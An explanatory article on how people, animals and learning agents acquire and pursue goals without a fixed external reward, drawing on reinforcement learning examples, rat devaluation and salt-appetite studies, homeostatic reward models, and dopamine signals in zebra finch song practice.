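# How agents with limited computation learn goals without a fixed external reward

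## Goals, rewards and agents with limited computation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence, and a family of models of animal learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In the standard case, someone else fixes the reward. For example, a programmer awards a point for each game won, or an experimenter gives a rat a pellet whenever it presses a lever. Animals, people and some machines also pursue goals that nobody scores for them. A young songbird practises to match a song it heard weeks before, a child makes up a game and follows its rules, and a language model can write its own exercises and mark them. Researchers study where these goals come from and how agents with limited memory, time or attention pursue them.

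A goal is a representation of a desired outcome or course of events that organises behaviour and changes with new knowledge of the world. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) identifies two properties of goals. First, they guide behaviour rationally, so someone who intends to run the Boston Marathon will train, eat well and turn up on the day. Second, they combine with one another and with new knowledge. A runner who also wants to avoid injury, and learns that stretching helps, will add stretching to the routine. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) notes that different fields use the word differently. Psychologists mostly mean the end state that a person or animal strives for, while reinforcement learning researchers mean whatever objective the agent optimises.

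### A corridor of five cells

A state is a configuration of the world as the agent perceives it, and an action is something the agent can do there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state or event, and the agent learns to accumulate this reward. Because an action may lead to reward only much later, the agent also needs to estimate the value of a state, which is the total future reward it can expect from that state, with later reward reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1.

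For example, suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells. The last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the other cells give no reward. With a discount of 0.9, each step away from the reward multiplies a cell's value by 0.9, so the first cell, four steps away, has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
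| Value when the goal is cell 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value when the goal is cell 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |

In these figures, the reward is attached to the cell the agent occupies, as in *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025). Another common convention is to attach it to the step into the last cell and give that cell a value of 0, which shifts the other numbers along by one place.

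An agent new to the corridor knows none of these values and learns them from prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between the outcome received, plus what the agent now expects, and what it expected before:

error = reward + 0.9 × (estimate for the next cell) − (estimate for the current cell)

Suppose the agent has learned that cell 5 is worth 1 but still estimates cell 4 at 0.5. When it steps from cell 4 to cell 5, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The error is positive because cell 4 was better than expected, so the agent raises its estimate for cell 4 by some fraction of 0.4. The error shrinks on later trips and reaches zero when the estimate is 0.9. Information about the reward spreads backwards in this way, one cell at a time. If all estimates start at zero, even an agent that corrects the whole error at every step needs five trips before cell 1 has its correct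 value.

Suppose the goal now moves to the first cell. The correct values reverse, but the agent still has the old ones, so from the middle of the corridor it goes right, away from the reward. The old estimates also shrink slowly. When the agent reaches cell 5, finds no reward and turns back towards cell 4, the error is only 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, because the update for cell 5 uses the old estimate for cell 4, which is still 0.9.

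Goal-conditioned learning avoids this. The agent learns one policy or value estimate that takes the current goal as an input, though someone or something still has to supply that goal. In Gershman's version, the reward is 1 when the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. For the corridor, the agent needs a table of 25 values, one for each pairing of cell and goal. When the goal moves, the agent reads a different row and walks left at once. The larger table takes more experience to fill, but the values here depend only on the distance to the goal, so an agent that learns this pattern again needs only five numbers.

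### The reward hypothesis

In the corridor, the goal and the reward are the same thing. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proposed in 2004 that something similar holds everywhere. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can usefully be thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a "received scalar signal", a single number that the agent receives at each step. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto are more guarded. They ask whether such a number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not", but add that it is surprisingly flexible.

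Rewards can express a wide range of goals. Engineers have taught robots to walk with a reward proportional to forward motion, and taught agents to escape mazes with a reward of −1 for every step they spend inside. A single reward can also combine competing concerns. For example, a robot arm can receive 1 for each object it places and a small penalty for each jerky movement. The algorithms are simple too. The corridor rule needs one multiplication, one addition and one subtraction per step, and it does not depend on what the reward represents. Abel and Ho observe that the history of reward has much more to do with this ease of computation than with the range of goals that rewards can express.

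A third attraction came from neuroscience. In the 1980s and early 1990s Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger central to motivation and learning. An unexpected reward set off a burst of firing. Once a cue reliably came before the reward, the burst moved to the cue, and if the reward then failed to arrive, firing dropped below its resting rate. In 1996 Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski showed that prediction errors in a simple learning model follow the same pattern. Not every recorded neuron behaved like this, but the match was close enough to persuade most neuroscientists who study reward that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors. This supports a claim about how brains learn from reward, but it doesn't explain where the reward comes from. The error is calculated the same way whether the reward is a drop of juice or, as in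 singing zebra finches, something the brain computes from the bird's own performance.

Reward in this sense is also distinct from pleasure and pain. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* recounts a 2023 public discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas made this distinction. An athlete, for instance, puts up with painful training for the sake of a later achievement. But if "reward" means whatever the athlete turns out to pursue, the hypothesis fits every athlete and predicts nothing about any of them. It is informative only if someone specifies the reward beforehand. The hypothesis also has formal limits. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and other theorems identify goals that the simplest rewards cannot express.

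### What "no fixed external reward" can mean

Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. By that convention, a rat's hunger lies outside the part of the rat that learns. The convention is convenient for mathematics, but it leaves unclear who or what set the rule for computing reward. In a stricter sense, a reward is external if its rule comes from outside the agent and does not depend on anything the agent has learned or chosen. An internal reward is a success signal that the agent computes for itself. An agent can lack a fixed external reward in three different ways.

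The rule may be inside the agent and still be inborn. In some models, eating is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to a set point, which the animal did not choose. Molinaro and Collins note that this explains why a burger loses its appeal after a heavy meal. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this case by adding hunger to the state, so that "food while hungry" and "food while full" become two states, each with its own fixed reward.

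In other agents, the rule itself is learned or chosen. Runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they set out to beat, so the same finish can please one runner and disappoint another. Molinaro and Collins draw on such findings to redefine reward as a signal that measures performance against the agent's current goal. Gershman concedes that a modeller can still turn this case into a standard problem with a fixed reward by adding the agent's internal condition and current goal to the state. He keeps goal choice and goal pursuit separate because the agent has a much smaller problem to solve once the goal is settled. However, the agent may then persist with a bad goal.

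Finally, an agent may have no reward at all. In classical planning, an older tradition in artificial intelligence, a goal is a logical statement about the world, such as "the agent is in cell 5". The planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes the statement true, in this case four steps to the right, without adding up rewards. It still needs an evaluator, the part of an agent or its surroundings that assesses how well a goal has turned out. In classical planning, the evaluator is a check that returns true or false.

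Psychologists have long distinguished between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. An activity is intrinsically motivating if people do it for its own sake. The idea of intrinsic reward goes back to observations of monkeys that spent long periods on puzzles without external reward. But an amateur painter who loves painting also wants a beautiful picture, and people absorb outside incentives into their own values. Molinaro and Collins conclude that the two kinds of motivation lie on a spectrum, and suggest that researchers consider the goals their subjects hold.

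### Stored values and planning

A bounded agent has too little memory, planning depth, attention or learning time to calculate the best behaviour in full. Every agent is bounded outside toy problems. Precup (2022), in *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, gives rough figures for the board game Go: 10¹⁷⁰ positions, games about 200 moves long and about 200 options at each move. No memory could hold a separate value for every position, and looking just four moves ahead means considering about 1.6 billion sequences.

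These limits affect which goals are worth having. If the agent in the corridor has no stored values and can look only two steps ahead, it foresees only cells 2 and 3 from cell 1. Neither gives a reward, so the agent has no reason to move. If it has the goal of reaching cell 3, it goes there and can then foresee the reward. An agent with unlimited computation wouldn't need this goal, because it could foresee the reward from cell 1.

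Limited agents can save computation by storing values, as in the corridor, and taking the action with the highest value. They can also plan by simulating experience with a world model, an internal model of what their actions lead to. Consider a rat in a maze with two successive turns and four boxes at the end. The two boxes down the left branch hold 4 and 0 units of food, and the two down the right hold 2 and 3. A well-trained rat turns left. The experimenter then puts the rat directly into the box that held 4 units, where it now finds only 1. A rat that plans can work out that the left branch now offers at most 1 unit and the right branch 3, so it turns right on the next run. A rat that relies on stored values turns left again, because the stored value of that first turn hasn't changed. It may have to run the maze many times before the change in the box affects that value.

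Planning is more flexible than relying on stored values, but it takes computation at every choice, and its accuracy suffers from errors in the model and from the shortcuts that make it feasible. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that animals have both systems and follow whichever is more reliable at the time. Planning is more reliable early in training because it combines short predictions that can be learned from little experience. With practice, the stored values become as reliable.

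### Telling a goal from a habit

Outcome devaluation is a laboratory version of the maze story. The experimenter trains an animal to act for some outcome, makes that outcome unappealing on a separate occasion, and then gives the animal another chance to act. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and afterwards injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third such session, the injected rats refused all the pellets. A day later, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered pellets.

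The rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the others from the start of the session. They had never pressed the lever and then felt ill, since there was no lever when they became ill. They also could not learn anything new from the pellets during the test, because they received none. The natural explanation is that they combined the knowledge that pressing brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now unpleasant. This planning explanation has wide support, though some psychologists prefer others.

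Adams then compared training lengths. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply after devaluation, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing, if anything more vigorously. A goal-directed action can therefore become a habit while looking much the same, and only a change in the outcome's value distinguishes the two. The test does not show where that value came from. A planning agent with an ordinary reward function would also stop pressing once it had learned that pellets now carry a low reward, so sensitivity to devaluation is evidence that an agent has a goal, but not that it lacks a reward function.

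### Four questions to put to any case

Claims about goals without external rewards are easier to compare when each one answers the same questions.

1. Where did the goal come from? Evolution, a designer, another agent, past learning and a choice made on the spot are all candidates, and one case may involve several of them.
2. What evaluates it? The evaluator may be a bodily signal, a remembered example, a line of code or another person, and its errors become the agent's errors.
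3. Which limit on computation matters? Too little memory, foresight, attention or practice can each favour a different kind of goal.
4. What would a plain reward model predict, with its reward stated in advance? Where such a model predicts the same behaviour, the behaviour alone cannot show that the agent has a goal of some other kind.

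## Hungry rats and people with a target

The same meal is worth more to a hungry animal than to one that has just eaten. One explanation is that animals value an outcome by how far it moves them towards a desired state, such as a normal level of salt in the blood. Psychologists have tested this idea by changing what rats need and checking whether they then pursue different things. Other researchers have extended it to people, whose targets can include savings, good health or the best symbol on a computer screen.

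### Rats that must eat the food first

In the devaluation test, experimenters make the food unpleasant. They can instead change the animal's need for it. For example, they train hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, feed them until they are no longer short of food, and then return them to the lever without delivering any pellets. A rat that knows pressing brings food, and doesn't need food, should press less.

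In 1992 the psychologist Bernard Balleine found no detectable drop in pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets while not hungry. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* replicated this result and found that the size of the effect depends on how much training the rats have had. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) found the same pattern with drink. The researchers trained very thirsty rats to work for a solution of sucrose or maltodextrin, another carbohydrate, and then made the rats less thirsty. The rats worked less only if they had already drunk the solution in the less thirsty state. According to the forum post *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, rats that become thirsty likewise behave as if sugar water were no better than before, unless they have drunk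 it while thirsty.

Psychologists call this incentive learning. The rat learns what a food is worth in a given bodily state by eating it in that state. It can plan because it knows that pressing brings pellets, but the value it attaches to the pellets comes from meals it ate when hungry. Storing that value spares the rat from reassessing every food whenever its body changes, but the rat has to eat the food again in the new state to update the value.

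### A disgusting taste that becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats can sometimes revalue an outcome without tasting it again. They used a solution about three times as salty as seawater. Rats normally find it disgusting and rarely drink it, so the experimenters ran it into their mouths through an implanted tube. Before each dose, a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and nothing followed a third lever. The rats did not have to press any of them. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

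The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state that laboratory rats normally never experience. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it, though none of them had ever tasted salt in this state. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. When their salt levels returned to normal, they lost much of their interest in the lever.

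An agent that relied on stored values would have avoided the salt lever, because every experience with it had been bad. The rats seem to have remembered the taste that followed the lever and valued that taste according to what their bodies needed at that moment.

This is hard to reconcile with incentive learning. Robinson and Berridge point out that in earlier experiments, salt-hungry rats did not take actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it while salt-hungry. The rats needed salt in both cases, so the type of need cannot explain the difference. They suggest that the cue explains it. A distinctive signal for salt becomes attractive as soon as the animal meets it, whereas a decision about an action depends on how valuable the animal remembers the outcome being.

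Other experiments fit this explanation. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, salt-depleted rats will drink a bitter or sour liquid without salt if they previously tasted it mixed with salt. But cues and actions are not always easy to separate. In a 1968 experiment by Krieckhaus and Wolf, a lever was both the signal for salt and the means of getting it, and salt depletion directly increased how much the rats pressed it.

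Dopamine's role is also less simple than the prediction-error account might suggest. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the response of dopamine neurons to salt depended on the animal's sodium balance, but blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region closely involved in motivation, did not change the animals' appetite for salt.

### Reward as a step towards a set point

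These experiments show that bodily need affects value, but they do not supply a rule for calculating it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed one. Each bodily variable, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point, and the animal's drive is the distance between its current state and its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

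reward = drive before − drive after

The formula for the drive raises each variable's deviation from its set point to a power *n*, adds the results and takes the *m*-th root of the sum. With *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, the drive for a single variable is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 50 and a portion of food adds 8 units.

| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
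|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | 400 | 144 | 256 |
| 40 | 48 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| 48 | 56 | 4 | 36 | −32 |

The same food is a large reward for a very hungry animal and a punishment for one that is nearly full, because it takes the nearly full animal past its set point. For an animal at level 40, the rule predicts that a portion of 10 units gives the maximum reward of 100, a portion of 20 gives no reward, and anything larger is punishing. Rival models that multiply the amount of food by the degree of hunger predict that larger portions are always better.

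Other choices of *n* and *m* let one need interfere with another. For example, if both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance. An animal that is short 10 units of food but has enough water then gets a reward of 8 from the portion. If it is also short 30 units of water, the same portion lowers the drive from about 31.6 to 30.1, a reward of about 1.6. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of such interference in animals, including the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

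They also prove that an agent that maximises discounted reward of this kind minimises its discounted distance from the set point. The discounting is essential because, without it, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, however dangerous the route is. In the squared version, an animal that goes straight from 40 to 50 gains 100. An animal that first starves down to 10 loses 1,500 and then gains 1,600, which also comes to 100. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the detour is worth −1,500 + 0.9 × 1,600 = −60, while the direct route is still worth 100.

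The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that animals act to reduce drives. His theory could not explain why animals act before they have any deficit. In one experiment, animals received a cue before daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with Keramati and Gutkin's reward learns to do the same, because warming up early keeps its temperature closer to the set point over the following hours.

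The evaluator in this model has to work quickly because digestion takes time. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate the effect of food and drink from taste and smell. This would explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not a key that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. It would also explain why animals work for saccharin, which is sweet but contains no energy. To reproduce overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food, regardless of need. The simulated agent then settles above its set point, so the reward no longer keeps its body stable.

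The model can reproduce both sets of rat results, depending on how the agent learns. An agent that stores a separate value for every combination of outside situation and bodily state has no useful value for the salt lever in a state it has never been in, so it has to taste the salt first, as in incentive learning. An agent that plans can predict the salty taste, work out how far it would move its salt level towards the set point, and approach the lever immediately. Keramati and Gutkin describe both kinds of agent, but their reward rule does not explain why a rat would revalue a cue in one way and the outcome of an action in another.

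### Set points that people acquire

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield argue that people have set points for much more than food and warmth. They start from what they call the reward paradox, which is that nature doesn't provide rewards the way a video game provides points. The taste of an apple is only a sensation, and the animal has to work out its value. They propose that people form new set points as they learn, for things such as financial stability, moral worth or professional status. An outcome is then rewarding to the extent that it brings the person closer to those set points.

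This could save a lot of computation. If a school student chose a career by planning alone, she would have to compare an impossibly large number of futures. If she first decides to become a lawyer, she can ask whether each option brings her closer to that goal. She needs a place at law school, so she needs good exam results, so she stays in to study. However, the comparison with hunger does not explain how she chose the goal.

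Juechems and Summerfield cite a finding that taxi drivers tend to work until they have earned a fixed amount, then go home even when customers are plentiful. Suppose a driver has a target of $200 a day and earns $40 an hour on a good day and $20 an hour on a bad one. The driver works 5 hours on the good day and 10 on the bad one, earning $400 in total. Working 7.5 hours on each day would earn $450 for the same hours. A daily set point predicts this behaviour, but a model in which drivers maximise income for their hours does not.

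Juechems also led an experiment in which people managed a virtual zoo and chose between offers of lions and elephants. They earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. People considered both the size of the offers and the imbalance in their zoo. But because the payment rewarded balance, anyone trying to earn as much as possible would also look for lions when they were short of them, so the choices do not show that people had a set point for balance. The brain scans are somewhat better evidence, because activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals.

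Juechems and Summerfield do not claim that every choice works like this. People buy shoes on impulse and eat dessert when they are full, and some of this behaviour may depend on pleasure alone.

### People who choose the smaller prize

A set point for money would make $1 worth more to someone who is below it. But the value of $1 also depends on what else was on offer. It is more satisfying when the alternative was nothing than when the alternative was $10. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, proposed that people in such experiments have the goal of picking the best available option, and that meeting this goal is itself rewarding. In their model, the reward that a person learns from is a mixture:

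reward = *w* × (1 if the choice met the goal, 0 if not) + (1 − *w*) × outcome

The weight *w* differs from person to person. With equal weights, an outcome of 0.1 that was the best in its context scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. An outcome of 0.9 that was the worst in its context scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If someone later chooses between the two, the model predicts that they will prefer the smaller outcome.

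People do make choices like this. In the largest of three earlier datasets that Molinaro and Collins reanalysed, 800 people learned about pairs of symbols. In some pairs, one symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the other gave 10 points 25% of the time. In other pairs, the odds were the same but the reward was 1 point. The experimenters then offered the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, against the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. People chose the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time.

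The main rival explanation is range adaptation. It involves no goal. Instead, the brain rescales each outcome according to the lowest and highest values in its context:

rescaled outcome = (outcome − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Under range adaptation, an outcome of 0.1 becomes 1 in a context that runs from 0 to 0.1, and an outcome of 0.9 becomes 0 in a context that runs from 0.9 to 1. Range adaptation therefore also predicts a preference for the smaller outcome. A plausible biological reason for range adaptation is that neurons have a maximum firing rate, and relative values make better use of their limited range.

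The three earlier datasets, with 935 participants in total, did not consistently favour one model. The goal model fitted best in the group of 800 and slightly better in a group of 75, many of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder. Range adaptation fitted slightly better in the remaining group of 60. Molinaro and Collins therefore designed a new experiment in which the two models make different predictions, and registered their predictions before analysing the results.

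Fifty participants learned about two sets of three symbols. In each set, the low symbol gave about 14 points, the middle one about 50 and the high one about 86. Participants saw all three symbols of a set together on some trials and only two on others. The two middle symbols differed only in which other symbols appeared with them. Participants always saw how many points each available symbol would have given.

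| | Middle symbol, first set | Middle symbol, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Average points | 50 | 50 |
| Other symbol on two-symbol trials | Low | High |
| Value under range adaptation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learning trials on which it was the best available | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| How often people chose it in the final test | 57% | 36% |
| Average rating out of 100 | 55.7 | 38.9 |

Range adaptation predicts no preference between the middle symbols, because each lies halfway between the lowest and highest values in its set. The goal model predicts a preference for the first, because choosing it often met the goal. When participants chose between the two directly, they picked the first 76% of the time. A second group of 55 people showed the same preference.

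Range adaptation could still explain the preference if participants treated each pair of symbols as a separate context. The first middle symbol would then be at the top of its range and the second at the bottom, so range adaptation would predict the same preference as the goal model. To make this explanation less likely, Molinaro and Collins ran a control experiment with another 50 people in which the third symbol stayed on the screen but participants could not select it. The preference remained. Keeping all three symbols visible encourages people to treat them as one context but does not guarantee it. Molinaro and Collins also leave to later studies a direct comparison with a recent model that values an outcome by its rank among the others in its context.

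All these experiments used points as outcomes, and points already had some value. An experiment by McDougle and colleagues used outcomes without prior value. Molinaro and Collins report in their review of goals that people can immediately treat neutral, unfamiliar outcomes as rewards, and learn from them, when those outcomes match their current goal. These outcomes meet no bodily need, unlike salt, and have no history of leading to other rewards, unlike money.

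### Can hunger be part of the environment?

Defenders of the ordinary reward model can reply that the reward rule stays fixed if hunger is included in the state. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* takes this approach, treating processes within the body as part of the agent's environment. Keramati and Gutkin's rule is also fixed, since the same set point and the same levels before and after a meal always give the same reward. The behaviour of hungry rats is therefore no evidence against the reward hypothesis.

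Juechems and Summerfield find the reply less convincing for people. A hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian, but it seems odd to call moods and moral convictions properties of the external environment. This is partly a dispute about words, since a modeller can add "vegetarian" to the state as easily as "hungry". But Sutton and Barto place hunger outside the agent because the agent cannot change it at will, and that reason is weaker for a target that people set for themselves and can revise.

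Enlarging the state also means an agent that stores values must store many more of them. Ten levels each of hunger, thirst and salt make 1,000 possible bodily states, so the five-cell corridor would need 5,000 values. Most of them would be useless until the agent had been in the corridor in the right bodily state, whereas the salt-depleted rats approached the lever the first time they saw it in that state. A fixed reward rule is compatible with what the rats did, but it does not explain how they did it without that experience.

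The reply also doesn't explain where the rule came from. Evolution is a reasonable answer for salt. Experimenters can also measure an animal's salt level before they test it, so the model makes testable predictions. A person's target is harder to observe. Molinaro and Collins assumed that their participants wanted to pick the best symbol, but acknowledged that some may also have wanted to finish quickly or to click on attractive pictures.

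## Zebra finches learning a song from memory

A young male zebra finch learns to sing without food rewards, praise or correction. He memorises the song of an adult male, usually his father, and then practises for weeks until his own song closely resembles it. He has to learn this target by hearing it, whereas the set point that regulates an animal's hunger is inborn. Neuroscientists understand how the finch practises much better than how he memorises the song.

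### Listening first, singing later

An adult's song usually has three to seven distinct syllables, each lasting 50 to 150 milliseconds, in a fairly fixed order. Qi (2024), in *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, describes two overlapping stages of learning. In the first, between about 25 and 60 days after hatching, the young male memorises the song, and hearing it as few as forty times a day can be enough. A bird that first hears a song after this period cannot memorise it or learn to sing normally.

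Practice begins at about 40 days of age with a noisy babble called subsong. The bird then produces recognisable syllables, which vary a lot from one attempt to the next. By about 90 days the song has settled into its adult form, after tens or hundreds of thousands of renditions.

While practising, the bird must be able to hear himself, though he no longer needs to hear his tutor. The clearest evidence comes from another species, the white-crowned sparrow, in which eight to ten months can pass between memorising and practising. In 1965 Konishi deafened sparrows during that gap, and their songs developed badly even though they had already memorised a song. The memory evidently does not specify which muscles to move, so the bird has to sing, listen and compare what he hears with the song he remembers.

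Comparing attempts with the remembered song helps only if the attempts differ. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, traced much of the variation to a forebrain region called LMAN. When they inactivated it with a drug, juvenile finches' songs quickly became far less variable until the drug wore off. According to Qi, silencing the region also temporarily halts the song's development.

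### Changing what adult birds hear

If a bird evaluates his own singing, changing what he hears should change the evaluation. In 2016 Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested this by playing a 50-millisecond sound over one chosen syllable while adult birds sang (*Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*). The sound was as loud as normal song, had similar frequencies, and covered the syllable in about 44% of renditions, chosen at random. Meanwhile, they recorded 125 neurons from 26 birds in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons.

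Seventeen of the neurons responded to the errors. After a distorted syllable, their firing fell by 75% on average, with a delay of about 58 milliseconds. After an undistorted syllable, it rose by 77% on average, just after the distortion would have come. The researchers identified 14 neurons that projected to Area X, the part of the basal ganglia devoted to song, and 13 of them were among these 17.

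The rise in firing after an undistorted syllable is more informative than the fall after a distorted one. An undistorted syllable was the bird's usual song, so it was better than expected only because the bird had come to expect distortion. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about 49% of the time and another about 20%. When undistorted, the first syllable raised firing by 67% and the second by only 22%. Firing fell by about the same amount for both when they were distorted.

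To test whether the neurons had responded to the snippet simply because it was unpleasant, Gadagkar and colleagues played the birds recordings of their own songs, with and without distortion, while the birds were not singing. The neurons responded no differently to the two versions, so the sound alone does not explain the response. One researcher told Science News Explores, in *How birds know what not to tweet*, that scientists still had to work out whether the bird interprets the neurons' signal as reward or punishment.

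Dopamine also affects how birds correct subtler errors. Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, used headphones to shift the pitch at which Bengalese finches heard their own songs. Birds with depleted dopamine adapted less well to the shift. But in all these experiments, experimenters interfered with a song the bird had already learned. A juvenile has to change many features of every syllable at once, without anyone distorting his poor attempts.

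### Dopamine during a juvenile's own practice

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, recorded six juvenile males practising their song between 61 and 100 days of age. The birds grew up with their parents and lived alone from about 47 days. The researchers used a virus to make cells in Area X produce a fluorescent dopamine sensor, and measured its light through an implanted optical fibre. They followed 25 syllables, described each rendition with 124 acoustic measurements, and scored it by how closely it matched the version the same bird sang after 90 days.

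They then compared each score with the mean of the previous 11 renditions. Dopamine rose above the day's average response after the best 10% of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell below it after the worst 10% for all 25. The rises came about 270 milliseconds after the syllable began and the falls about 240 milliseconds after. Between these extremes, the response changed steadily with relative quality.

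Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect copy, and a bird sings two renditions of equal quality several days apart.

| | Earlier day | Later day |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the rendition | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average of recent renditions | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Shortfall from a perfect copy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Quality minus recent average | +0.10 | 0 |

A signal that measured only the mismatch with the target would be the same on both days, whereas a prediction error would be positive on the earlier day and zero on the later one, because the bird has come to expect singing of that quality. Kasdin and colleagues tested this by estimating how strongly each recent rendition predicted the current dopamine response. The results fit a prediction error. Dopamine was higher when the current rendition was better and lower when previous renditions had been better, and older renditions had less influence.

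The corridor agent's learning rule would produce the same pattern. Suppose the bird corrects its expectation by a tenth of each error. If it expects 0.60 and sings a rendition of quality 0.70, the error of +0.10 raises its expectation to 0.61, so the next rendition of quality 0.70 gives an error of only +0.09. The bird needs only one running estimate per syllable, which gives older attempts less weight, rather than a separate memory of each of its last 11 attempts.

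Qi gives another reason to expect a relative signal. If dopamine measured absolute similarity to the tutor's song, there would be almost no dopamine at the start of practice, when the bird has the most to learn, and a lot in adults. But adults' dopamine neurons fire slowly. With a moving standard, an improvement in similarity from 0.20 to 0.30 produces as strong a signal as one from 0.80 to 0.90.

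Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. For each block of 150 renditions, Kasdin and colleagues found the direction of acoustic change most closely associated with high dopamine, such as toward a higher pitch. Over the next 600 renditions, the song tended to move in that direction. When a song changed direction sharply, dopamine was associated with the new direction but not the old one. This suggests that dopamine helps determine how the song changes, but Kasdin and colleagues say that proving it would require switching dopamine on or off for particular syllables in juveniles.

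Qi, Schreiner and colleagues at Duke University reached a similar result with a different measure of quality in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (2025). They studied juveniles learning the song of an adult tutor. As Qi explains in the dissertation behind this work, the team trained one neural network to compress an image of each syllable into 32 numbers, and another to estimate the bird's age from those numbers. A syllable is advanced for the bird's age if the estimate is higher than his real age, for example 75 days for a 70-day-old bird. Dopamine was higher in the 10% of renditions that were most advanced for the bird's age than in the 10% that were least advanced.

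The Duke team also used drugs to block one type of dopamine receptor in the song region of the basal ganglia. The birds sang as much as before but improved more slowly. In earlier work that Qi describes, destroying the dopamine neurons that supply this region prevented juveniles' songs from becoming more like the tutor's. These experiments are good evidence that song learning depends on dopamine. They don't show that the brief rises and falls in dopamine guide learning, because the drugs and lesions disrupted more than those brief changes.

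Both research groups measured quality by the bird's own development, not by the tutor's song. If dopamine reinforced some arbitrary sound, the adult song would contain more of that sound, and earlier renditions that contained it would seem to be of higher quality. The link between dopamine and the adult song therefore does not show that the bird compares his song with his tutor's. Kasdin and colleagues have more direct evidence that he does. When a juvenile was adding an element of the tutor's syllable to his own, dopamine was higher on the renditions that included it. Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds*, also found neurons in LMAN whose firing changed with similarity to the tutor's syllables.

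### What else dopamine signals

Dopamine in the song region increases whenever a bird sings, however well or badly. This surprised the researchers, according to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off*. Kasdin and colleagues had to subtract the average response to singing before they could examine the effect of quality. Prediction errors alone do not easily explain this increase, because a signal that measures surprise should not rise every time the bird does something it does thousands of times a day.

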